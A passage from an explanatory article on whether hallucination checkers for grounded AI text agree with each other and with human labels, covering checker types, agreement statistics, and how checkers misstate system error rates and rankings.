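# Do hallucination checkers agree with each other and with human rankings of AI systems?

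## What a hallucination checker does and what agreement means

Large language models sometimes hallucinate, which means they write things that are false or that the text they were given doesn't support. One way to reduce hallucination is grounded generation, in which the model receives a source, such as a document, retrieved passages or a data table, and has to write only what the source supports. Examples include summarizing an article and answering a customer's question from a manual. Even then, models add details, mix up facts and contradict the source.

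People can find such errors by comparing each output with its source, but that is slow and expensive, so developers use checkers, also known as factuality metrics or fact verifiers. A checker is a program that takes a source and a text and returns a label or score for whether the source supports the text. A company that runs one over a thousand summaries from each of fifty AI systems can publish a hallucination rate for every system and rank them. How meaningful the rates and ranking are depends on the checker, and checkers work in quite different ways.

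Take an invented news item as the source:

> The Eiffel Tower closed on Monday because its staff went on strike. The operator will refund tickets bought online. It expects to reopen the tower on Wednesday.

A model summarizes it in three sentences:

1. A staff strike closed the Eiffel Tower on Monday.
2. The tower first opened in 1889.
3. It should reopen on Wednesday, and the operator will refund all tickets.

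Sentence 1 is supported. Sentence 2 is true, but it is unsupported because the date is not in the source. Sentence 3 is also unsupported, because a claim counts as supported only if everything in it follows from the source. The source supports the part about Wednesday, but according to the source, only people who bought online get their money back.

### Support and truth

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a simple test: a source supports a claim if an ordinary reader would accept the claim with "According to the source" in front of it. Sentence 2 fails, although the date is right. The test allows inference. If a source gives February 1943 as George Harrison's birth date and November 1968 as the release date of his first solo album, it supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, even though the number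 25 is not in it. The test also takes context into account, because nobody can check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and what date is meant. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of the test, because the quality of the source needs to be measured separately.

Some researchers treat true additions less strictly. In FaithBench, a collection of summaries with human labels, annotators marked content like sentence 2 as "benign". FaithBench counts benign summaries as consistent with the source, while *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) excludes them from its tests.

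*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) sets out two criteria for judging an answer that comes with a short reference. Under the support criterion, an answer is a hallucination if any claim in it does not follow from the reference. Under the truth criterion, it is a hallucination only if a claim contradicts the reference or is specific and false. The criteria give different results when a correct answer adds a true detail that is not in the reference.

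A human annotator labelled 900 answers as true or not, and several language models then labelled the same answers under a prompt that asked whether they were supported. On the 300 answers written by Mistral-7B, a small model, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 that the annotator had passed and passed none that the annotator had flagged. Claude Opus 4.7, with the same prompt, flagged 28 that the annotator had passed and passed 18 that the annotator had flagged. When the prompt asked about truth instead, disagreements with the annotator fell from 144 to 57 for GPT-5.4 and from 46 to 44 for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.4 may have applied the support wording more literally. Valjakka and colleagues had no human labels for support, so its 144 flags are not necessarily mistakes about support.

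### Kinds of checker

An entailment classifier takes two passages and outputs three probabilities: that the first supports the second, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither. To check sentence 3, a program pairs it with each sentence of the news item and keeps the highest support probability. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example. The source is "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." and the summary is "The Knicks beat the Bucks." The support probability is 0.03 from the first source sentence and 0.08 from the second, so the summary scores 0.08 and fails. Pairing by sentence can miss support that is spread across sentences. "The strike should keep the tower shut until Wednesday" draws on two sentences of the news item, and neither supports it alone.

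A question-answering metric picks a phrase from the summary, generates a question that the phrase answers, has another model answer the question from the source, and compares the two answers. From sentence 3 it might pick "all tickets" and generate "What will the operator refund?" The model's answer from the source is "tickets bought online", which overlaps only in part, so the score drops. From sentence 2 it might generate "When did the tower first open?" The source doesn't answer that question, and QAFactEval, which Fabbri and colleagues built, gives such questions zero. The final score is an average over the questions, so it depends heavily on which phrases the program picks.

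Trained claim checkers, like entailment classifiers, take a source and a claim and return a score, but their training data is different. For *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) created synthetic examples. For the claim that a stadium in Tijuana holds 3,000 people, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only together: building work doubled the capacity, and the earlier capacity was 1,500. A document containing both sentences became a supported example, and a document missing one became an unsupported example after a check that the claim had lost its support. A model trained on such pairs has to check every fact in a claim and combine information from several sentences, as it would for the claim about the strike lasting until Wednesday. The team used 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from an older entailment dataset. Their best model, with 770 million parameters, performed nearly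 as well as the GPT-4 of early 2024 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost.

An LLM judge needs no extra training. A general language model receives a prompt with the news item, sentence 3 and an instruction, and returns a verdict. The prompt defines what counts as support, and its wording and format affect the results. Tamber and colleagues ran GPT-4o with three published prompts, one for lists of claims and two for whole summaries, and its average score over four datasets ranged from 73.0% to 77.4%. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) improved 11 of 12 models by adding nine worked examples to the prompt.

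A pipeline can split an answer into claims before passing them to any of these checkers. Sentence 3 becomes "The tower should reopen on Wednesday", which is supported, and "The operator will refund all tickets", which is not, so the reader can see where the error lies. The pipeline in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has a language model copy the claims word for word, because the model might correct an error while paraphrasing and the verifier would then miss it.

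The evidence that splitting makes the verdicts more accurate is mixed. Tang and colleagues found that it raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and lowered their own best model's by 1.4, at two to four times the cost. *FaithLens* (2025), which presents a newer trained checker, reports some improvement at a similar extra cost.

Splitting sentences into claims also changes what the hallucination rate measures, from the share of sentences that are unsupported to the share of claims. In the summary about the tower, two of the three sentences are unsupported (67%), as are two of the four claims (50%).

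### From a score to a verdict

Many checkers output a score, so someone has to choose the threshold at which a sentence counts as supported. A sentence that scores 0.6 passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.7. Tang and colleagues use the midpoint of each checker's range, usually 0.5, while Fabbri and colleagues pick the threshold using a set of labelled examples. The choice can affect how well a checker appears to perform. SummaC-CV, an entailment checker that learns how to combine its sentence-by-sentence scores, trailed the best MiniCheck model by 12.6 points at the midpoint and by 3.8 points with thresholds tuned to each dataset.

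Long sources cause a different problem, because small models accept only a limited amount of text at once. Checkers usually cut the source into chunks, check the claim against each, and keep the best result. In the small checkers that Tang and colleagues compared, chunks were mostly 350 to 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A claim passes if one chunk supports it, but a claim whose evidence is spread across several chunks may not be supported by any one of them.

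*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives such an example. The source is a list of rules for a free trial, and the claim is that verified new users can get one seven-day extension. One rule limits the extension to the free trial, another limits it to new users who have verified their identity, and a third, further down, sets the length at seven days. When the source is split into two-sentence chunks, no single chunk supports the claim. The pipeline then checks the claim against the full source, and the claim passes.

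The claim labels must then be combined into one label for the whole response. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) uses the strict rule that a single unsupported claim fails the response. The summary about the tower fails under this rule, and would fail even if sentence 2 were its only fault. Longer responses are more likely to fail. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being unsupported, a response with ten claims fails about 40% of the time. Some checkers average their sentence scores instead, so one bad sentence in ten has little effect on the response's score.

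### Counting a checker's errors

Suppose that people have labelled 100 claims from one system, and that checker 1 has labelled the same claims:

| | Checker 1: supported | Checker 1: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: supported** | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| **People: unsupported** | 8 | 12 | 20 |

"Positive" here means "supported", though some papers, including one by Valjakka and colleagues, use it the other way round. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of supported claims that the checker labels supported, which is 72 of 80, or 90%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of unsupported claims that it labels unsupported, which is 12 of 20, or 60%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 75%. Averaging matters because most claims are usually supported. A checker that labeled every claim supported would be right on 80 of these 100 claims, but its balanced accuracy would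 be 50%, the same as random guessing.

Two checkers can have the same balanced accuracy but flag very different numbers of claims. If checker 2 has a TPR of 60% and a TNR of 90%, its balanced accuracy is also 75%, but it flags 50 claims where checker 1 flags 20, and only 18 of its 50 flags are right. An audit of a checker's flags measures this last proportion, 36%, which is easy to mistake for the TNR. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports such an audit of VeriScore, a pipeline that checks claims against evidence from the web. Annotators confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels and 65% of its "unsupported" labels, but neither figure is a TPR or a TNR.

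All of this assumes that the human labels are correct, but some are wrong, so a checker that disagrees with them may be right. Seo and colleagues reviewed 1,749 examples from 14 datasets and found 6.7% mislabelled and another 9.1% ambiguous. One ambiguous case depended on whether a reader knows that "Red Devils" means Manchester United. After they corrected the errors and removed the ambiguous examples, a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model fell from second place to fifth among nine checkers. Yu and colleagues relabelled a widely used dataset called RAGTruth and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original annotators had.

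### Same flags, right rate, right order

Balanced accuracy measures how well one checker's verdicts match human labels on individual claims. Users often want to know something else, and they tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether two checkers flag the same items, whether a checker gives the right error rate for a system, and whether it ranks systems in the same order as human labels do.

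To measure agreement on flags, Godbole and Jia divide the number of items that both checkers flag by the number that at least one of them flags. Say checker 3 flags 20 of the 100 claims, and 10 of those are among the 20 that checker 1 flags. Together they flag 30 different claims, so the overlap is 10 out of 30, or 33%. They also give the same label to 80 of the 100 claims, but that share is high only because both pass most claims.

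Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) gives the formula for labels of this kind:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two checkers would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Here it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), two classifiers that judged the faithfulness of models' written reasoning agreed on 73.1% of 10,276 cases, but their kappa was only 0.28. Kappa is also uninformative when one side gives every item the same label. In two of the three experiments in *ragR* (2026), the annotators rated every answer fully relevant, which makes kappa 0 by construction.

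Estimation bias is the checker's estimate of a system's error rate minus the rate from human labels. People found 20 unsupported claims in 100. Checker 1 also flags 20, but it misses 8 of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 8 supported ones. These errors cancel, so its bias is zero. Checker 3 also has zero bias, but only half of the claims it flags are also flagged by checker 1. Checker 2 flags 50 claims, so its bias is +30 percentage points.

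A checker's bias, meaning its average error across systems, does not show whether it ranks them correctly. Suppose human labels give two systems hallucination rates of 10% and 14%. A checker that reports 20% and 24% overstates both rates by 10 points but still ranks the systems correctly. A checker that reports 13% and 11% matches the human average of 12% but ranks them in the wrong order.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings match. Suppose human labels rank six systems, from fewest errors to most, as A, B, C, D, E, F, and a checker ranks them C, A, B, F, D, E. Of the 15 pairs of systems, four are inversions, or pairs the checker puts in the wrong order, because it places C ahead of A and B, and F ahead of D and E. Without ties, tau is 1 minus twice the share of inverted pairs, which here is 1 − 2 × 4/15, or 0.47. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.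 With so few systems it is a coarse measure, since each inversion lowers it by 0.13.

Tau also falls by the same amount whether a checker swaps two nearly equal systems or two that are far apart. Godbole and Jia therefore use a two-proportion z-test to check whether each pair differs significantly. The test divides the gap between two error rates by the gap that chance alone would typically produce in samples of that size. With 200 claims from each system, error rates of 20% and 15% give z = 1.3, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. With 1,000 claims each, the same rates give z = 2.9. Godbole and Jia run the test on the human labels and again on the checker's. They count an error when only one set of labels shows a significant difference, and a major error when both do but in opposite directions.

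## Two checkers with equal accuracy that flag different claims

Developers often choose a checker by its balanced accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of human-labelled examples. Godbole and Jia re-evaluated five checkers and found that the two best had almost the same balanced accuracy but flagged quite different claims on many datasets.

### The benchmark and the checkers

The examples come from LLM-AggreFact, which Tang, Laban and Durrett assembled to test MiniCheck. It now combines 11 datasets of sources, claims and human labels. Some contain summaries of news articles, interviews or meetings. Others contain answers from chatbots and search engines, steps of model-written reasoning, or Wikipedia sentences paired with the pages they cite. A claim is normally one sentence, but in AggreFact-CNN it is a whole news summary, averaging 3.2 sentences. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*,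 which introduces the benchmark's public ranking, describes the annotators as experts.

The ranking uses each checker's unweighted average balanced accuracy across the 11 datasets, so a small dataset counts as much as a large one. The test data contain 29,320 claims, according to *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), a report on a commercial pipeline that combines three models. Of these, 16,371 come from RAGTruth and only 358 from WiCE, the Wikipedia dataset.

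Godbole and Jia used the development data, a separate portion meant for tuning. They also split RAGTruth into its four parts, for a total of 14 datasets, because the tasks differ. The parts contain summaries of CNN articles, summaries of recent news, answers to search queries, and descriptions of businesses written from Yelp data.

All five checkers date from 2024. Two are LLM judges, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo, and three are trained claim checkers from the MiniCheck family. The largest MiniCheck model is Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B ("Bespoke"), a 7-billion-parameter model from Bespoke Labs. Bespoke and GPT-4-turbo had the highest average scores, 77.4% and 76.2%.

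### How far the flags overlap

Godbole and Jia found that on 5 of the 14 datasets, less than 50% of the claims flagged by either GPT-4-turbo or Bespoke were flagged by both. The share was below 65% on 9 of the 14. If two checkers flag equally many claims and this share is 50%, a third of each one's flags are on claims that the other passed.

The two checkers flag different claims partly because one can be stricter than the other without scoring better or worse. The table gives the percentage of supported claims passed (TPR) and unsupported claims flagged (TNR) on five of the datasets.

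| Dataset | GPT-4-turbo: TPR / TNR | Balanced accuracy | Bespoke: TPR / TNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 97.8 / 28.8 | 63.3 | 94.0 / 30.5 | 62.3 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum (interviews) | 96.3 / 40.7 | 68.5 | 91.6 / 52.5 | 72.1 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 74.4 / 85.5 | 80.0 | 64.7 / 90.7 | 77.7 |
| ExpertQA | 68.5 / 53.1 | 60.8 | 53.2 / 66.8 | 60.0 |
| RAGTruth, Yelp part | 92.6 / 76.9 | 84.7 | 80.8 / 82.4 | 81.6 |

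The contrast between the checkers is most extreme on ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions from experts in many fields. GPT-4-turbo passes 68.5% of the supported claims and flags 53.1% of the unsupported ones. Bespoke's rates are nearly the reverse, and the two checkers' average rates differ by less than one percentage point.

The two checkers would still give a user very different amounts to read. About one ExpertQA claim in five is unsupported. In a set of 1,000 claims with 200 unsupported, GPT-4-turbo would flag 358 at these rates (252 supported and 106 unsupported) and Bespoke would flag 508 (374 and 134). GPT-4-turbo could flag at most 358 of the 508 claims that Bespoke flags, or 70%. Balanced accuracy doesn't show this difference because it weights a percentage point of TPR and TNR equally, although here a point of TPR is eight claims and a point of TNR is two.

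For each checker, the two rates differ by more than 20 points on 7 of the 14 datasets. The TNR is the lower rate on 12 datasets for GPT-4-turbo and on 9 for Bespoke. On AggreFact-CNN, both checkers pass nearly all the good summaries but miss about 70% of the bad ones.

A user can partly fix this by moving the threshold, since Bespoke outputs a score and a lower threshold would make it pass more claims. But at the same threshold of 0.5, Bespoke misses almost half the unsupported claims in interview summaries and rejects more than a third of the supported ones in FactCheck-GPT. The benchmark average doesn't show whether the checker will be too lenient or too strict on a new kind of text, so a user needs some labelled examples of that text to find out.

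### Equally strict checkers can disagree too

Suppose a system has written 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. Checkers 4 and 5 both have a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%, so each has a balanced accuracy of 80% and flags 160 claims. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that among claims with the same human label, one checker is equally likely to flag a claim whether or not the other did.

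| | Checker 4 flags | Checker 5 flags | Both flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 unsupported claims** | 70 | 70 | 49 |
| **900 supported claims** | 90 | 90 | 9 |
| **Total** | 160 | 160 | 58 |

Together the two checkers flag 262 different claims, and both flag 58 of them, an overlap of 22%. Balanced accuracy doesn't measure this overlap. With the same two rates, it could be anywhere from 14%, if the checkers shared as few flagged claims as possible, to 100%, if they flagged identical claims.

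The overlap is low in large part because unsupported claims are rare. If 500 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the same two checkers would flag 400 each and share 250, an overlap of 45%. When most claims are supported, even a modest rate of false alarms produces more false flags than true ones, and independent false alarms rarely fall on the same claim.

So some of the low overlap that Godbole and Jia found is expected. The overlap was lower on the nine datasets where fewer than a quarter of the claims are unsupported. They don't compare their figures with what independent errors would produce, so the overlaps alone don't show how different the two checkers' mistakes are. Low overlap is a practical problem for users whatever its cause, because most systems that people want to check make few errors.

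### What this does to error analysis

In error analysis, developers read flagged outputs, sort the mistakes into types and decide what to fix first. A team that reads only checker 4's flags sees 70 of the 100 real errors, mixed with 90 false alarms. Checker 5 flags 21 of the errors that this team misses. Godbole and Jia point out that a single checker may give a biased selection of a system's errors, in which case the team fixes the wrong thing.

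A comparison by Hobbs and Hinson illustrates such a bias. On AggreFact-CNN's test data, their pipeline caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models, applied to each summary as a whole, caught 21. The errors that only the pipeline caught were mostly single wrong details, such as two sides swapped, a wrong time or quantity, or a writer the article never names. A developer who relied on the single model would conclude that the summarizer rarely makes such errors.

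Using two checkers helps if they make different mistakes. In the invented example, counting every claim that either checker flags catches 91 of the 100 real errors but adds 171 false alarms. Counting only the claims that both flag leaves 58, of which 49 are real errors. These figures assume that the checkers make mistakes independently, but real checkers tend to make the same ones.

### The same comparison on checkers of 2026

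*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared two current models on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact's development data, 45 from each dataset. One was TypeSafe's Jev, a "decision model" that chooses an answer from a fixed list and attaches a probability, without writing any text. The other was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which cost 187 times as much to run.

The two checkers had balanced accuracies of 73.3% and 73.8%, a difference well within chance. But they disagreed on 15.2% of the claims, and Jev passed 46 of the 198 unsupported claims while Astra passed 28. Balanced accuracy doesn't show that difference, which would matter a great deal to a company that wants to stop unsupported claims from reaching its customers.

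Although do Rosario and Atef don't report how many flags overlap, their figures imply it. Of the 265 claims that Jev or Astra flagged, both flagged about 190, or 72%. That is higher than the overlap between GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke on most datasets, but 40% of the claims in this sample are unsupported, and overlap rises when unsupported claims are common, so the difference isn't evidence that newer checkers agree more. A fairer comparison is with the overlap expected if the two models made errors independently at the same rates, which is about 47%. Jev and Astra therefore share far more of their verdicts, including wrong ones, than chance would produce.

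*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar result on a different task, grading text against a list of criteria. Where Jev was most confident and wrong, the LLM judges nearly always made the same mistake, about twice as often as they would have if the errors were independent. A second checker may therefore add less than its quite different design suggests.

Agreement between checkers is still useful evidence. Two of the three models in Hobbs and Hinson's pipeline are decision models. When both classified a claim as supported with high confidence, the claim was supported in 98.7% of 5,911 cases, compared with 78% of all claims in the test data.

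The trade-off between the two rates also persists. On a sample of 2,992 test claims, one of those decision models passed 89.5% of supported claims and caught 67.8% of unsupported ones. The pipeline's third member, a general frontier model, passed 79.7% and caught 79.5%. Their balanced accuracies differ by one point.

### Which of the two was ahead?

Godbole and Jia report conflicting averages. In their text, Bespoke leads GPT-4-turbo by 77.4% to 76.2%, but in an appendix table, GPT-4-turbo leads by 76.9% to 76.7%.

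The first set seems to come from the public ranking. The model's documentation, Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck*, gives the model's score there as 77.4%. The scoring code in Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck 7B* runs on the test data and takes a plain average over the datasets. The appendix table instead uses the development data and counts RAGTruth four times, once for each part.

The reversal comes from the averaging. GPT-4-turbo beats Bespoke on three parts of RAGTruth and ties on the fourth, so counting RAGTruth four times favours GPT-4-turbo. If the four scores in the table are first averaged into one, Bespoke leads again, 76.2% to 75.8%. This is an approximation, because the public ranking scores all RAGTruth claims together. But Bespoke would probably lead either way, because its lead on the other ten datasets adds up to 6 points and GPT-4-turbo's biggest lead on any part of RAGTruth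 is 4.4. The change of data explains why Bespoke's lead is about a point in one place and a fraction of a point in the other.

The averaging method can affect a score far more than this. When Do Rosario and Atef pooled their 495 claims instead of averaging over datasets, Jev's balanced accuracy rose from 73.3% to 79.3%, even though no verdict changed.

Neither order of the two 2024 checkers means much anyway, and the same goes for the current leaders. Hobbs and Hinson read the ranking in mid-November 2026, when decision models held the top five places:

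| Checker | Maker | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 79.5 |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 79.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 78.7 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | 78.7 |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | 78.5 |

The best of them is only about two points above Bespoke's 2024 score. Hobbs and Hinson's own pipeline, which their company sells, scored 79.51%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78.5% to 80.5%. All five published leaders fall inside that interval or on its edge. The pipeline beats nimble-v4-max by 0.06 points, but a different verdict on one unsupported AggreFact-CNN summary would move the average by 0.08 points, because that dataset has only 57 unsupported summaries. The test labels are public, so any of these models may have seen them in training.

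### Are the human labels right?

Godbole and Jia list among their limitations the assumption that the benchmark's labels are accurate and leave little room for ambiguity. The TPR, TNR and balanced accuracy depend on this assumption, but the overlap figures don't, since they come from the checkers' verdicts alone.

The review by Seo and colleagues, which found about 16% of its examples mislabelled or ambiguous, drew on all 11 datasets and three others. Four language models first judged every example. Two of the paper's authors then read each example where at least one model disagreed with the human label and three LLM judges approved of that model's reasoning. Of the 344 examples they read, 117 had wrong labels and 159 were ambiguous. The model was plainly wrong in only 68, or a fifth. These examples were hard for people too, and the two readers agreed on just 52.4% of them in the first round.

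Seo and colleagues warn against applying their 16% total to the full datasets, because they had first discarded many unclear claims and balanced the two labels. Nobody reread a label that all four models accepted, so any mistake those models shared with the annotators remains. This may favour checkers that resemble the four models. Seo and colleagues left the four out of their ranking, but OpenAI's o1 is related to two of them. Its macro F1, a score that gives the two labels equal weight, rose by 12.7 points after the clean-up, while that of the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck rose by 7.8. Any such advantage could partly explain why MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth.

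Most of the doubtful labels were "unsupported". In the AggreFact-CNN sample, 47 examples had that label before the review and 21 after it. In ExpertQA, the number fell from 50 to 29. RAGTruth's original annotators, by contrast, seem to have missed hallucinations, since Yu and colleagues found many more than they did.

AggreFact-CNN and ExpertQA are also the two datasets on which the leading checkers of 2026 do worst. Hobbs and Hinson report that the top six published systems score between 59.0% and 60.6% on ExpertQA, no better than GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke did on the development data. Bad labels are a likely reason that two years of better models have brought no improvement. On AggreFact-CNN, the same six systems score 63.9% to 67.8%. Bad labels can't fully explain those scores, because the pipeline reached 76.5% against the same labels, largely by checking summaries one sentence at a time.

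Ambiguity also explains only a small part of the disagreement between checkers. Seo and colleagues found that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two strong models of early 2025, gave the same verdict on 69.2% of the 159 ambiguous examples and on 85.3% of the other 1,590. At those rates, they disagreed on about 49 ambiguous examples and 234 others, so roughly five in six of their disagreements were on examples not classified as ambiguous in the review.

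## How far checkers misstate error rates and rankings of systems

A checker can be wrong about individual claims and still give the right error rate for a system, if its missed errors and false alarms cancel out. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know how often the system hallucinates. To test whether the mistakes cancel out, Godbole and Jia grouped the benchmark's claims by the system that wrote them, then compared each system's human-labelled error rate with the rate from each checker. Twelve of their 14 datasets have output from more than one system. Nearly all the systems date from 2023 or earlier, and the checkers are the same five from 2024.

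### Five checkers on the same summaries

Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024), in *TofuEval*, had language models summarize interviews and council meetings, each time with a focus on one topic. Professional linguists then labelled every sentence. The interview half is called TofuEval-MediaSum. In the portion of it that Godbole and Jia use, the linguists' error rates for the six systems all lie between 18.6% and 20.4%. The checkers' rates are much further apart:

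| System | Human labels | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-3.5-turbo | Bespoke | MiniCheck-Flan-T5 | MiniCheck-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-Extra | 19.2 | 6.3 | 13.7 | 15.7 | 24.8 | 31.4 |
| Model A | 19.7 | 11.7 | 15.0 | 18.2 | 26.6 | 33.2 |
| Model B | 20.4 | 12.7 | 19.0 | 18.7 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Model C | 20.0 | 12.4 | 17.2 | 15.2 | 23.4 | 32.1 |
| Model D | 18.6 | 11.2 | 15.2 | 17.8 | 23.0 | 29.7 |
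| Model E | 19.3 | 12.6 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 25.9 | 31.9 |

GPT-4-turbo underestimates every system's error rate, by up to 12.9 points, and MiniCheck-RoBERTa overestimates every system's, by up to 15.1. A team using GPT-4-turbo would conclude that about one sentence in nine is unsupported, while a team using MiniCheck-RoBERTa would conclude that about one in three is. The two checkers have almost the same balanced accuracy on this dataset, 68.5% and 68.8%.

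The errors grow when one unsupported sentence is enough to fail a whole summary. By human labels, 49.0% of Model-Extra's summaries fail. GPT-4-turbo's labels give 19.2%, which is 29.8 points too low, and MiniCheck-RoBERTa's give 78.8%, which is 29.8 points too high.

A checker's bias can be larger on summaries than on sentences because one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary fail. As a simplified example, suppose that every summary has three sentences and that errors fall on them independently. If 19.5% of sentences are unsupported, 48% of summaries fail (1 − 0.805³). A checker that flags 11% of sentences fails 30% of summaries, and one that flags 32% fails 69%. The first checker's bias grows from −8.5 points on sentences to −18 on summaries, and the second's grows from +12.5 to +21.

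When responses are very long, the bias can instead disappear from the share of answers that fail. On LFQA, a dataset of long answers to questions, people labelled 78.9% of one GPT-3 system's claims unsupported, while GPT-4-turbo flagged only 62.7%. But both found at least one unsupported claim in every answer, so both counted 100% of the system's answers as failed.

### Who the six systems are

GPT-4-turbo's largest error is on Model-Extra, which Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues describe in their data notes only as "one more model", added after the original five. If it were another OpenAI model, the error might be a sign that LLM judges favour related models, but nobody outside the project can tell whether it is. GPT-4-turbo also shows no sign of favouritism on the council-meeting half of the dataset, where it puts Model-Extra's error rate at 15.1%, slightly above the human figure of 14.0%.

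Still, the error on the interviews would mislead anyone who ranked the systems by whole summaries. Model-Extra ranks last of the six by human labels but first by GPT-4-turbo's. Chance may explain part of the difference, since there are only about 105 summaries per system.

The rates for the other five systems, models A to E, are oddly close, from 37.5% to 41.9%. The original models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, Vicuna-7B and three sizes of WizardLM. Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues found a much wider gap between them, with errors in 24.0% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's interview summaries and 51.4% of those by the smallest WizardLM.

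According to the notes, the public data omit the models' names and shuffle their order for each topic, so "model A" seems to refer to different models on different topics. The counts support this. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced 36 faulty summaries out of 150 (24.0%) in the full dataset. Model D, which has the fewest faulty summaries of the five lettered models, has 39 in the development portion alone, so none of the letters can stand for GPT-3.5-Turbo throughout.

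The near-tie at 19% to 20% is therefore an artefact, because each letter from A to E stands for a mixture of the same five models. The bias figures are still valid, since a checker should give the right error rate for a mixture too. But comparing A to E can't show whether a checker ranks systems correctly.

### Where a reported error rate comes from

Let p be a system's true error rate, meaning the share of its claims that are unsupported. A checker flags some of those claims correctly, in the proportion TNR. It also wrongly flags some of the supported claims, in the proportion 1 − TPR. Adding the two gives the rate that it reports:

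reported rate = p × TNR + (1 − p) × (1 − TPR)

On the interview summaries, p is 19.5%. GPT-4-turbo has a TPR of 96.3% and a TNR of 40.7%, so it would flag 10.9% of all sentences (7.9% correctly and 3.0% falsely). MiniCheck-RoBERTa has a TPR of 74.9% and a TNR of 62.7%, so it would flag 32.4% (12.2% correctly and 20.2% falsely). Both totals closely match the table.

The reported rate is right when the errors the checker misses, p × (1 − TNR), equal its false alarms, (1 − p) × (1 − TPR). For Bespoke on these summaries, the two are equal at a true rate p of 15%. The actual rate is not far above that, so Bespoke's estimates look accurate even though it misses almost half of the unsupported sentences. With the same TPR and TNR on a dataset with a true rate of 50%, it would report 30%.

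A checker overstates error rates below this break-even point and understates those above it, which helps explain why the same checker can report too high a rate on one dataset and too low a rate on another. In Reveal, a dataset of model-written reasoning steps, people labelled 67% to 79% of each system's claims unsupported, and all five checkers reported too low a rate for all three systems. In RAGTruth, the human rates run from 0.6% to 26.7%, and the checkers' rates are nearly always too high. This also supports Godbole and Jia's conclusion that users can't trust a checker's rates on a new dataset without some human labels.

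When a system rarely hallucinates, most of a checker's flags are false alarms. As the true hallucination rate p falls to zero, the reported rate falls only to 1 − TPR, the share of correct claims that the checker wrongly flags. A checker with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70% would report a rate of 10% for a system that never hallucinates and 10.6% for one that gets 1% of its claims wrong. In the second case, 93% of the flags would be false.

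Newer checkers also misstate error rates. For a system with a true error rate of 10%, the true positive and true negative rates that Hobbs and Hinson measured in 2026 imply that one of their decision models would report 16% and the frontier model in their pipeline would report 26%, although the two have nearly equal balanced accuracy.

### Headroom

Researchers who build a benchmark want to know how much room it leaves for better systems. Godbole and Jia call this headroom and measure it as the lowest error rate of any system tested. If the best system makes almost no errors, the benchmark is close to solved.

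On the interview summaries, the headroom is 18.6% by human labels, 6.3% by GPT-4-turbo and 29.7% by MiniCheck-RoBERTa. For whole summaries, the figures are 37.5%, 19.2% and 58.7%. The system that determines the headroom also differs. It is model D by human labels and Model-Extra by GPT-4-turbo.

The worst case is the part of RAGTruth in which models describe businesses from Yelp data. Human annotators found 2.7% of GPT-3.5-turbo's claims unsupported, the lowest rate of any system, but the lowest rate MiniCheck-Flan-T5 reported for any system was 37.1%. Counted by whole description, the corresponding figures are 5.7% and 59.7%. A team relying on this checker would keep trying to fix a problem that GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, had mostly solved.

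Godbole and Jia also found larger errors for small systems than for large ones. On RAGTruth's summaries of recent news, GPT-4-turbo overstates the headroom by 7.3 points among the 7-billion-parameter systems and by 0.8 points among OpenAI's two. The formula predicts the opposite for a checker with a fixed TPR and TNR. As the true error rate p rises, there are more errors to miss and fewer supported claims to flag wrongly, so an overestimate should shrink. But the small systems have higher true error rates, and the checker overstates their rates more. The samples are small, but this suggests that the checker's TPR or TNR depends on which system wrote the text.

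### When a biased checker still ranks correctly

For ranking, that dependence matters more than the bias itself. The formula can also be written as

reported rate = (1 − TPR) + p × (TPR + TNR − 1)

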